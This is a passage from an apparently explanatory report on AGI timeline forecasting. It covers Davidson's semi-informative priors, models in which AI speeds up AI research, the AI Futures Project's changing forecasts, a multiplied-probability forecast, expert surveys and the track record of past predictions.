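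The calculation adapts Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance in the first year, which implies a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research. Davidson replaced the 50% with a lower "first-trial probability" of 1/N. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v)

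where v sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson preferred v = 1.

Suppose N is 300. After 64 failed years, from 1957 to 2020, the chance for 2021 is 1/364. Every further failure adds one to the denominator, so the chance of no AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

or 95.8%, which leaves 4.2% for AGI. Laplace's starting point would have given 20%.

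In this example, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concluded that the lack of AGI so far is weak evidence against getting it soon. People who put the probability far below 4% must have expected from the start that AGI would take many centuries.

The result depends mostly on N, which Davidson chose by comparing AGI with other projects:

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
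|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, perhaps 1/300 or even 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Ambitious technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI least. For the first class, Davidson listed 11 achievements that took a median of 75 years. The list includes only successes, so he tried to allow for the fields that failed by using a cautious figure of 1/300. He called all of these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

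He also tried defining a trial as a given percentage increase in total research or in compute, instead of a year. This raises his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8% for research and 15% for compute, because both were growing fast, so the next 16 years would contain many trials. His weighted average, which includes a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, was 8%, and he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

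If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version gives a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance of AGI by 2036. This is lower than the 2021 estimate only because six more years have passed without AGI, and gains in AI capabilities during those years don't affect it. A forecaster can start from the 2.6% and add other evidence. Raising it to 50% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 37, or roughly five independent observations that each double the odds.

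### Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Davidson's 2023 model keeps Cotra's idea of a compute requirement but has AI take over tasks gradually. Once AI does some of the research, software and chips improve faster, which allows AI to do more tasks. John Crox later tested the model against Epoch AI's data.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends this loop to the whole economy. Its first part turns investment into effective compute. The second uses effective compute to estimate the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. The third calculates how much the economy then produces, and some of that output pays for more AI. Users choose the inputs, such as how much compute full automation requires and how efficient chips can become, so GATE shows what their assumptions imply rather than giving a single forecast. It also assumes that a planner chooses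 investment to maximise people's consumption over the long run, which real companies may not do.

In all such models, a great deal depends on whether research labour can stand in for compute. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ. In a simplified version that gives labour and compute equal weight,

research speed = ((L^ρ + C^ρ) / 2)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where L and C are labour and compute as multiples of their present amounts. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(L × C). If compute stays fixed while AI multiplies research labour, research speeds up by these factors:

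| Elasticity σ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

At a value of 0.5, adding AI researchers can never more than double the speed of research, because they all end up waiting for experiments to finish. At a value of 2, they find other ways to make progress, such as learning more from small experiments.

The elasticity also determines whether the feedback loop sustains itself. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each doubling of AI's capability takes 1.3 times as much work as the last, and that each doubling also doubles research labour. With σ at 1, every doubling multiplies research speed by √2, or about 1.41. That is more than 1.3, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. With σ at 0.5, the first three doublings multiply research speed by 1.33, 1.2 and 1.11. Only the first of these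 factors exceeds 1.3, so progress speeds up once and then slows.

Extra compute would relax this limit, and in GATE a growing economy pays for it. But GATE makes rapid expansion costly, since factories and data centres take time to build. It leaves out data shortages, and it assumes that methods improve equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments contradict.

No trial has measured σ for AI research. Barnett's low-compute innovations suggest it is fairly high, while scale-dependent methods suggest it is low. It may also be low over a few months and higher over several years, once researchers have reorganised their work around cheap labour and scarce compute.

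### How the AI Futures Project dates the automated coder

The AI Futures Project's model also has a feedback loop, but the project focuses mainly on an earlier milestone, the automated coder. This is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model requires an estimate of the effective compute needed to reach this milestone, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates it in three ways.

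The original method extrapolates METR's time horizons until they reach the length of task an automated coder would need to handle. Nobody knows what that length is. Daniel Kokotajlo first required a three-year horizon at 80% success, then cut this to one year in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The authors say it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

They now give most weight to coding uplift. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so that it starts from zero when AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI currently makes coding twice as fast, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The time needed is

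log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) × 5 ≈ 21 months

which leads from August 2026 to May 2028.

The revenue method is based on a trend in which the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. It extends that trend and relies on a guess about how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder. An acknowledged limitation is that revenue also depends on factors besides capability, such as profit margins and how much compute companies set aside for customers.

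Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him nearly the same date. He chose the uncertain inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that its authors may have chosen values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried to choose them before looking at the results.

### Why the medians moved later and then earlier

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described full automation of coding in 2027. In a note added that November, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

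Those medians then shifted to later years. Eli Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. The July change followed corrections to the project's model and METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced programmers down. The November change came from early results of a new model.

In 2026 the dates for an automated coder came back towards the present:

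| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the first move. The horizon grew faster on METR's revised tasks, and new models stayed on the faster trend, so Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Coding tools were also selling well, with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passing $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release.

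The August forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible, with no government or voluntary slowdown. They also have wide uncertainty around their medians. Lifland's 80% interval runs from June 2027 to October 2070.

### Criticism of the first model

The model published with *AI 2027* drew detailed criticism in 2025, much of it about the accelerating curve described earlier, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon grows from one hour to 20,000 hours, or ten working years, in 31 months. Starting from 15 seconds adds only five months, whereas it would add 32 months if every doubling took four months. Critics objected that the measured horizon therefore hardly affected the forecast date, and that the choice of curve had too little justification. The model gives no new argument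 for acceleration to someone who doesn't already expect it.

Lifland and his co-authors discussed the problems with their main critic, corrected the model and later replaced it. Lifland had already allowed for mistakes by putting his own median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, at 2030, later than the model's December 2028. He still adds some time for undiscovered errors, but less than before, because he thinks the new model is better tested.

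The new model is still very sensitive to how quickly doublings get easier. Partly for that reason, and because a complicated model can fit past data well and still predict badly, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents an alternative with 8 inputs instead of 33. The same sensitivity is part of why the AI Futures Project switched to uplift in August, since uplift depends less on the shape of the curve.

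### The November 2026 update

Three months later the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts again, mainly because of METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up about 1.9-fold. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

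In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. He also gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. This means an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without it. All the authors now think one will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task will exist before 2028.

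Several simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Another estimate used the same team's existing model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May 2026 moved the dates later.

The filtered result deserves less weight than the simple extrapolations. If an observation had less than a 4% chance under the model, either the observation is misleading or the model is wrong, and keeping only a wrong model's most extreme runs doesn't correct it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch but reached no firm conclusion.

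The observed speedup is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised if overall progress had sped up by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be between 1.24 and 2.6. Outsiders can't narrow this range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

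Other forecasters reacted in the same direction but to different degrees. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that simply extrapolating the trend implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and asked why people had needed METR to tell them what the companies were already saying. Based on the company data described earlier, Naam thinks the project's forecasts are far too fast.

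### Multiplying the probabilities of necessary steps

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at a drug company, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, reached almost the opposite conclusion in 2023. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* lists ten things that must happen by 2043 for AI to do nearly all human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

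| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not delay it past 2043 | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause such a delay | 90% |
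| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply the probabilities of ten steps and get 0.4%. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number. Even if every step had a 79% chance, the product would be only about 10%.

The obvious objection is that the steps are correlated. For example, a world that has invented AGI will invest far more in chips, so success at one step makes success at another more likely. The paper addresses this by stating that its probabilities are conditional. It assumes that a world on track for AGI would build power plants and chip factories far faster than today, but would also face higher risks of war and regulation.

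If the conditional probabilities are right, this answers the objection about correlation, but not the related objection that success at one step can make up for failure at another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and cleverer AI can work with clumsier robots. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if the project needs every step. Suppose instead that a project succeeds if the total of five independent quantities, each following a bell curve, is above average. The chance that all five are above average is 1/2⁵, or about 3%, but the project's chance of success is 50%.

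The authors replied to a critic who raised this point that their probabilities were conditional, as they had said before, and that their figures for wars and pandemics already allowed for many such events that would not delay AGI past 2043. They thought the deeper disagreement was about how much AI would speed up its own development, and that a fast feedback loop would make their numbers look too low. The evidence for such a speedup has since grown.

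Their 16% for the least likely step also rests on a high estimate of the brain's computing capacity. They put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's range. They did allow for AGI needing up to 10,000 times more or less computation than a brain, and for better chips making up for worse software within that step. But if Carlsmith's range is more accurate, 16% is much too low.

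### Which input moves each model most

For each model, the table varies one influential input and keeps the others fixed. The models' authors or their critics have treated these ranges as possible, except for the elasticity range, which uses the illustrative values above.

| Model | Input changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative priors, by calendar year | First-trial probability, from 1/1,000 to 1/100 | AGI by 2036 goes from 1.5% to 8.9% |
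| Simplified feedback model | Elasticity of substitution, from 0.5 to 2 | A thousandfold increase in labour speeds research up 2-fold or 266-fold |
| AI Futures model, using time horizons | How quickly doublings get easier | Automated coder arrives in 2028 or 2049 |
| AI Futures Project's simple uplift model | Present uplift, from 4 down to 1.04 | Automated coder arrives in September 2027 or spring 2030 |
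| Multiplied steps | Chance of running costs below $25 an hour, from 16% to 100% | Transformative AGI by 2043 goes from 0.4% to 2.5% |

Other inputs matter less. Moving the start of Davidson's count from 1956 to 2000 raises his central estimate only from 4.2% to 4.8%. In the uplift model, a doubling time of seven months instead of three and a half delays the automated coder by 15 months, and requiring an uplift of 32 instead of 20 delays it by less than four months. In the forecast that multiplies steps, changing any single step leaves the answer well below 10%. Cheap AGI would probably also need fewer chips, but treating both the cost and chip steps as certain gives only 5.4%.

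The inputs that move the results most are largely judgements, although most of the models also contain measurements, such as the number of years since 1956, total spending and compute, and the length of tasks AI can complete. Present uplift is a partial exception, since trials and surveys have tried to measure it, but their estimates vary enormously. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in METR's polls, Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. Using 12 as the coding uplift would put the automated coder only four months away.

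Better evidence could settle some of these inputs much sooner than others. A company could estimate the elasticity of substitution by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute, and a randomised trial could narrow the range for uplift. Neither experiment would help estimate the first-trial probability, which depends on which past projects one thinks AGI resembles.

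## Expert surveys, forecasting platforms and the record of past forecasts

Surveys and forecasting platforms collect people's estimates of when AGI will arrive instead of calculating a date from a model. Respondents can weigh evidence that no model includes, but they rarely explain how that evidence led them to a date. Readers therefore have to judge the estimates by who gave them, how the question was worded, and how accurate similar forecasts have been.

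### Current medians

AI Impacts has the longest series of expert surveys, which Katja Grace has led since 2016. According to Portfolio, researchers in the first survey saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, and that date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. The wait until the 50% date therefore fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

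For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. Only about 10% of those invited replied, so people with strong views about AGI might be overrepresented. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in the 2023 round and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that people underrate the survey because they misunderstand its method. The companies with the most advanced systems now publish less at these venues, so their researchers are probably underrepresented, which may matter more than the low response rate. The answers also predate the release of any model with a time horizon of even an hour, because AI Impacts collected them in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

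The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is smaller, but its members answer repeated surveys. Its experts include computer scientists, people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

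Metaculus is a website where anyone can post a forecast and revise it at any time. Its question about "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass four tests: a Turing test, Winograd schemas, school mathematics and an old video game. Another question, about the first "general" AI, requires a harder Turing test, high scores on knowledge and programming tests, and the ability to assemble a model car.

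A much smaller poll by the website Cybernews gives the earliest date for AGI from researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, reports that 22.3% of the poll's 103 respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The median respondent therefore expected it in about three years.

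| Forecast | Who answered, and when | What they were forecasting | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2,778 researchers, 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
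| Metaculus | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | First "general" AI | October 2032 |
| Cybernews poll | 103 researchers, October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | About 2029 |

Part of the spread comes from differences in definition. A system that passed all of Metaculus's tests could still be worse than a good accountant at accountancy, and it would then not be AGI by the institute's definition. But the institute's definition is less demanding in one respect, since it doesn't require physical work.

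The groups also differ. People who choose to forecast AI on Metaculus are probably more excited about it than the average economist. The Cybernews sample is small and hard to interpret, and its answers are hard to reconcile. Just over half of the respondents thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% thought it existed already or would within five years, so at least 18% must have said both.

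In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, platforms and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that this agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. The methods aren't very independent, though, because their forecasts all shifted in response to the same language models and the people involved read one another's forecasts.

The shift also looks smaller when measured from an earlier survey. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave 2040 to 2050, about the same as researchers do now, although that survey asked about a less demanding level of AI. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the median forecast was 2060 for AI that can do almost all economically relevant tasks.

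### How wording changes the answer

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that different people answered the questions about tasks (median 2047) and occupations (median 2116). No respondent therefore had to reconcile the two answers. Someone asked both questions in a row might well have noticed the conflict and changed one answer.

Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for a year or a probability. What AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities version asks for the year by which AGI has, say, a 50% chance of being feasible. The fixed-years version names a year and asks for the probability. A consistent forecaster would describe the same distribution either way, but people tend to give later dates when the question fixes the years. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, which is as large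 as the whole change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts used both versions each time, so framing is unlikely to explain that change, but it does make any single median less meaningful.

The published curve also depends on how analysts process the answers. Each researcher gives three points, each a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must use judgement both in fitting a smooth distribution to each researcher's points and in combining the distributions. Suppose three researchers give AGI by 2040 probabilities of 10%, 20% and 90%. The average is 40% and the median is 20%. Either is a defensible summary, but neither shows how strongly the three disagree.

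### The panel's scenario question

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as the chance experts gave it.

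These are different quantities. One forecaster might be certain that 23 out of every 100 panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Another might see a 23% chance that progress is so fast that every panelist chooses that scenario, and otherwise expect none to choose it. Both would answer 23%, but only the second thinks that most of the panel might choose the rapid scenario. In the discussion that followed, even a forecaster who had taken part in the survey misread the question.

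*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) also objected to the scenarios themselves, arguing that the slow one already described something close to AGI and left no option for people who expected less. A defender of the survey read the slow scenario as AI that does some of the tasks in various jobs without replacing the workers. He added that respondents expected only 28% of the panel to choose it, so most of them can't have thought it too ambitious for the lowest option. The critic replied that a high figure could just as easily have been cited as evidence that respondents had ignored the framing, so the answers can't show whether the question was biased.

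That reply is right. To find out how much the wording mattered, someone would have to ask similar people a differently worded question. The institute accepted the first complaint and corrected its report. Its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, now gives the figure as a share of panelists.

The institute's 2050 date for AGI avoids the worst of this problem because the question was when *most* of the panel will agree that AGI exists. But the answer is still a prediction about the panel, so a forecaster who expects her colleagues to be slow to admit this should give a later date than her own estimate of when AGI will arrive.

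### What 95 old predictions can show

The best-known attempt to check past forecasts is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). From a collection of public statements going back to 1950, they took 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the statement. Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or current predictions from those that had already failed.

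The finding about experts rested on a mistake. In 2016 Grace pointed out that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column about how each person had reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of several methods, and they agreed that this was an error. When AI Impacts sorted the people by occupation, it found that researchers working specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. This doesn't show that either group was better at forecasting, since AGI had not arrived.

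The comparison with failed predictions also has limits. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the failed predictions exclude any that named a later year. Predictions that look identical can also differ in accuracy. A prediction that AGI was twenty years away was wrong in 1972, but the same prediction made in 2012 will have been right if AGI arrives in 2032.

The collection also overrepresents people who wanted to announce a date, since a confident enthusiast might have published several predictions, while a researcher who thought the question unanswerable would rarely have published one. Many statements were also vague, and someone had to convert each into a single year.

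Experts have long predicted AGI within a generation, and so far those whose dates have passed were wrong. The latest AI Impacts median, 18 years after the survey, falls within the same 15-to-25-year range. This record should make people suspicious of the median, but it is little evidence for any other date.

### Short-term forecasts that can be scored

Forecasts for the next year or two can be checked, and forecasters at first expected AI to improve much too slowly. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the best model reached 50%. The forecasting website did not let people enter very wide ranges, which probably made the error look larger. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, a 2022 essay by the blogger porby,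 argues that the forecasters badly underestimated progress even allowing for this.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, gives a better comparison. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast long-term risks and many nearer events, then tried to persuade one another. By 2025, four of its AI questions had answers. Three were about scores on the tests MATH, MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI reached that standard in July 2025.

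| Question | Average probability superforecasters gave to what happened | Average probability experts gave to it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too slow, and the superforecasters were slower. If each group were one forecaster and the four results were independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts would be

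(21.4/9.3) × (25/7.2) × (43.5/20.1) × (8.6/2.3) ≈ 65

But the results weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all four. The true ratio is probably closer to what one or two questions would give, between 2 and 13.

The experts and the other group were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. They expected too much progress in some climate technologies, so they weren't simply cautious about technology in general. People who did well on short-term questions did not differ systematically from the rest in their views about the long-term risks.

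The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a later round of the institute's expert panel and concludes that recent test results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

People who follow AI closely did better at forecasting 2025. In a survey at the start of that year, which the AI Futures Project later reviewed with Epoch AI, they were about right as a group on benchmark scores, underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The same group's median forecast for human-level AI was 2030. They were already unusually optimistic about AI progress, so their success is no evidence that typical experts have corrected their mistake.

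### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has also graded its own predictions for 2025 in *AI 2027*. On the quantities it could measure, progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a later check raised this to about 75%. (If the scenario had a test score rising by 20 points in a year and it rose by 13, the pace would be 65%.)

In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At a constant 65% of that pace, this would take

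23 / 0.65 ≈ 35 months

and happen around March 2028. At 75% it would take about 31 months, until November 2027. The delay is short because the forecast was so near. A forecast that was too fast by the same factor over twenty years would be wrong by many years.

The pace probably won't be constant, though. The scenario's later stages depend on AI speeding up AI research, which had barely started in the part that could be graded. If AI speeds up research less than the scenario assumes, the remaining events would fall further behind schedule, while the recent speedup at Anthropic, if it lasts, would help them catch up.

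Some of the misses also reflect flaws in the tests more than AI progress. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified for mid-2025, and the best models got about 75%. According to the calculation in the benchmark section, faulty questions might have limited even a perfect programmer to about 84%.

Forecasts written in prose are harder to grade than numerical ones. *Situational Awareness*, a two-year scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, grades his prediction that leading AI models would stay secret. The very best models are still proprietary, so he was right on a narrow reading. The scorer marked him down on a broader reading, because his policy conclusions needed it, but admits that others could disagree. The descriptions in the *AI 2027* scenario left the same room for interpretation, and the people who wrote them also graded them.

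### Company leaders

Some of the boldest forecasts come from people who run AI companies. Elon Musk said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, and in March 2024 that it would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. *Situational Awareness* lists his current date for AGI as the end of 2026. The first two forecasts failed, and each new date was only a year or two away when he gave it.

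In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within twelve. He did not say whose code he meant. In May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. Anthropic may have reached 90% much closer to his date if experimental scripts are counted, but the rest of the software industry certainly did not. Amodei was right that AI would write a growing share of code, but his dates were too early if he meant merged code or the whole industry. His error was much smaller than Musk's, and most experts in 2025 would probably have predicted slower progress than occurred.

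Selected failures like these can't show how accurate company leaders are in general. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in 2011 that he expected human-level AI around 2028, and he has hardly changed that date since. His forecast looked eccentric for years and now looks close to those on Metaculus. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives roughly even odds of AGI by 2030, and neither his date nor Legg's has arrived yet.

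Unlike outsiders, leaders of AI companies know about unreleased models, but they also have a reason to impress investors. A reader can't tell from a single statement how much each of these influenced it. If the statement gives a date and a clear definition of AGI, readers can at least check it later.

### Undoing recent updates

Forecasts of AGI can't yet be scored, but anyone can test whether their own is consistent. The blogger porby suggests undoing your recent updates and asking whether you would have believed the forecast that remains. In 2008 he would have guessed a median of 2080 or 2090. He moved to about 2050 after AlphaGo, and to about 2030 by 2022, after GPT-3 and the models that followed it.

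He then considers someone whose median estimate for AGI in 2022 was still 2080. Either the progress of the previous decade did not surprise this person, in which case their model must have predicted it, or it did, and they used to expect AGI much later than 2080. He suspects that many people with long timelines fit neither description. They may have first thought about the question after some surprising result and picked a number that didn't sound too crazy.

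The test is easiest to apply in odds:

earlier odds = present odds / likelihood ratio of the evidence since then

Suppose someone gives AGI by 2040 a 10% chance today, and thinks that progress since 2020 was 20 times as probable if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Her odds are now 1 to 9, so they must have been 1 to 180 in 2020, a probability of about 0.6%. If she would actually have said 5%, the same evidence should have taken her to

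1/19 × 20 ≈ 1.05

or about 51%. Either she is exaggerating how strong the evidence was or her present forecast is too low.

The same test applies to short timelines. Someone who gave AGI by 2030 a 10% chance in 2020 and gives it 90% now needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81. If they can justify a ratio of only 10, the probability should be about 53%.

A forecast can pass this test and still be wrong, since a consistent forecaster may have started from a bad prior. The test is also less reliable when it depends on memory, because people who have watched AI improve for years tend to recall having expected it. A written forecast from 2020 is therefore better evidence than an honest recollection.

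Forecasts can also be checked for predictable changes, because a forecaster who expects to raise her probability next year should raise it now. She can't consistently give more than a one in ten chance that her probability will later grow tenfold, so if she is at 5%, she can't think it likely that she will soon be at 50%. The AI Impacts medians have moved earlier three times in a row, which might mean that researchers as a group react too slowly. Individual forecasters show no such steady drift. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks people who have published several forecasts. They generally moved to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, nearly all who changed their forecasts in 2025 moved to later ones, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. FutureSearch, which published the comparison, says that some of the forecasts fit its definition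 of AGI only loosely.

### Running the method on past data

A forecaster with an explicit method can also pretend that it is some earlier year, use only the data available then, and see what the method would have predicted. Take the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was one hour in February 2025. The seven-month doubling time that METR published the next month would have predicted

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 hours

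for February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month with a horizon of 12 hours, or about 7 without the tasks METR had made public. The long-run trend was too slow on either figure. A four-month doubling time would have given 8 hours, but a forecaster who picks it now already knows how the year turned out.

The main danger of testing forecasting methods on past data is that, with enough methods to choose from, one of them will fit by luck. The data can also reflect knowledge that came later. METR measured the time horizons of models from 2019 with tasks it assembled years afterwards, so nobody in 2019 could have drawn the trend line. For a fair test, a forecaster should choose the method before testing it and try it from several starting years.

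Because AGI has not arrived, past data can only show that a method's dates for AGI were too early. The rule "AGI is twenty years away" fails for every starting year up to 2006. Moravec's method of matching computers to the brain also fails, and one of the main inputs to Cotra's model was badly wrong. A method that always put AGI in 2100 would have passed every such test so far, even if it were a bad method.

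### Why a good year may not carry over

Someone who predicted 2025 benchmark scores well has shown they can extrapolate scores for a year. To forecast AGI, they also have to know which scores would amount to AGI, and no result so far has tested whether they do. Byrnes and Kokotajlo could agree on every benchmark for the next twelve months and still disagree about AGI, because Byrnes doesn't expect language models to reach it. If both predict the same scores, the likelihood ratio between their views is 1, so the results wouldn't favor either view, however accurate the predictions are.

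Small errors also grow with time. Suppose one forecaster expects effective compute to grow fifteenfold a year and another expects tenfold. After one year their predictions differ by a factor of 1.5, which would be hard to detect in test scores. After ten years they differ by a factor of

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

Dozens of questions resolved in a single year can still provide little independent evidence. If investment had collapsed in 2025, for example, forecasters would have been too optimistic about both test scores and revenue. The forecasters who got the benchmarks right that year may have understood AI better than Steinhardt's forecasters did in 2021, or they may have expected fast progress in a year that happened to be fast. A record covering several years, including both a slowdown and a speedup, would make it much easier to distinguish skill from luck, but AGI may arrive before forecasters have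 one.
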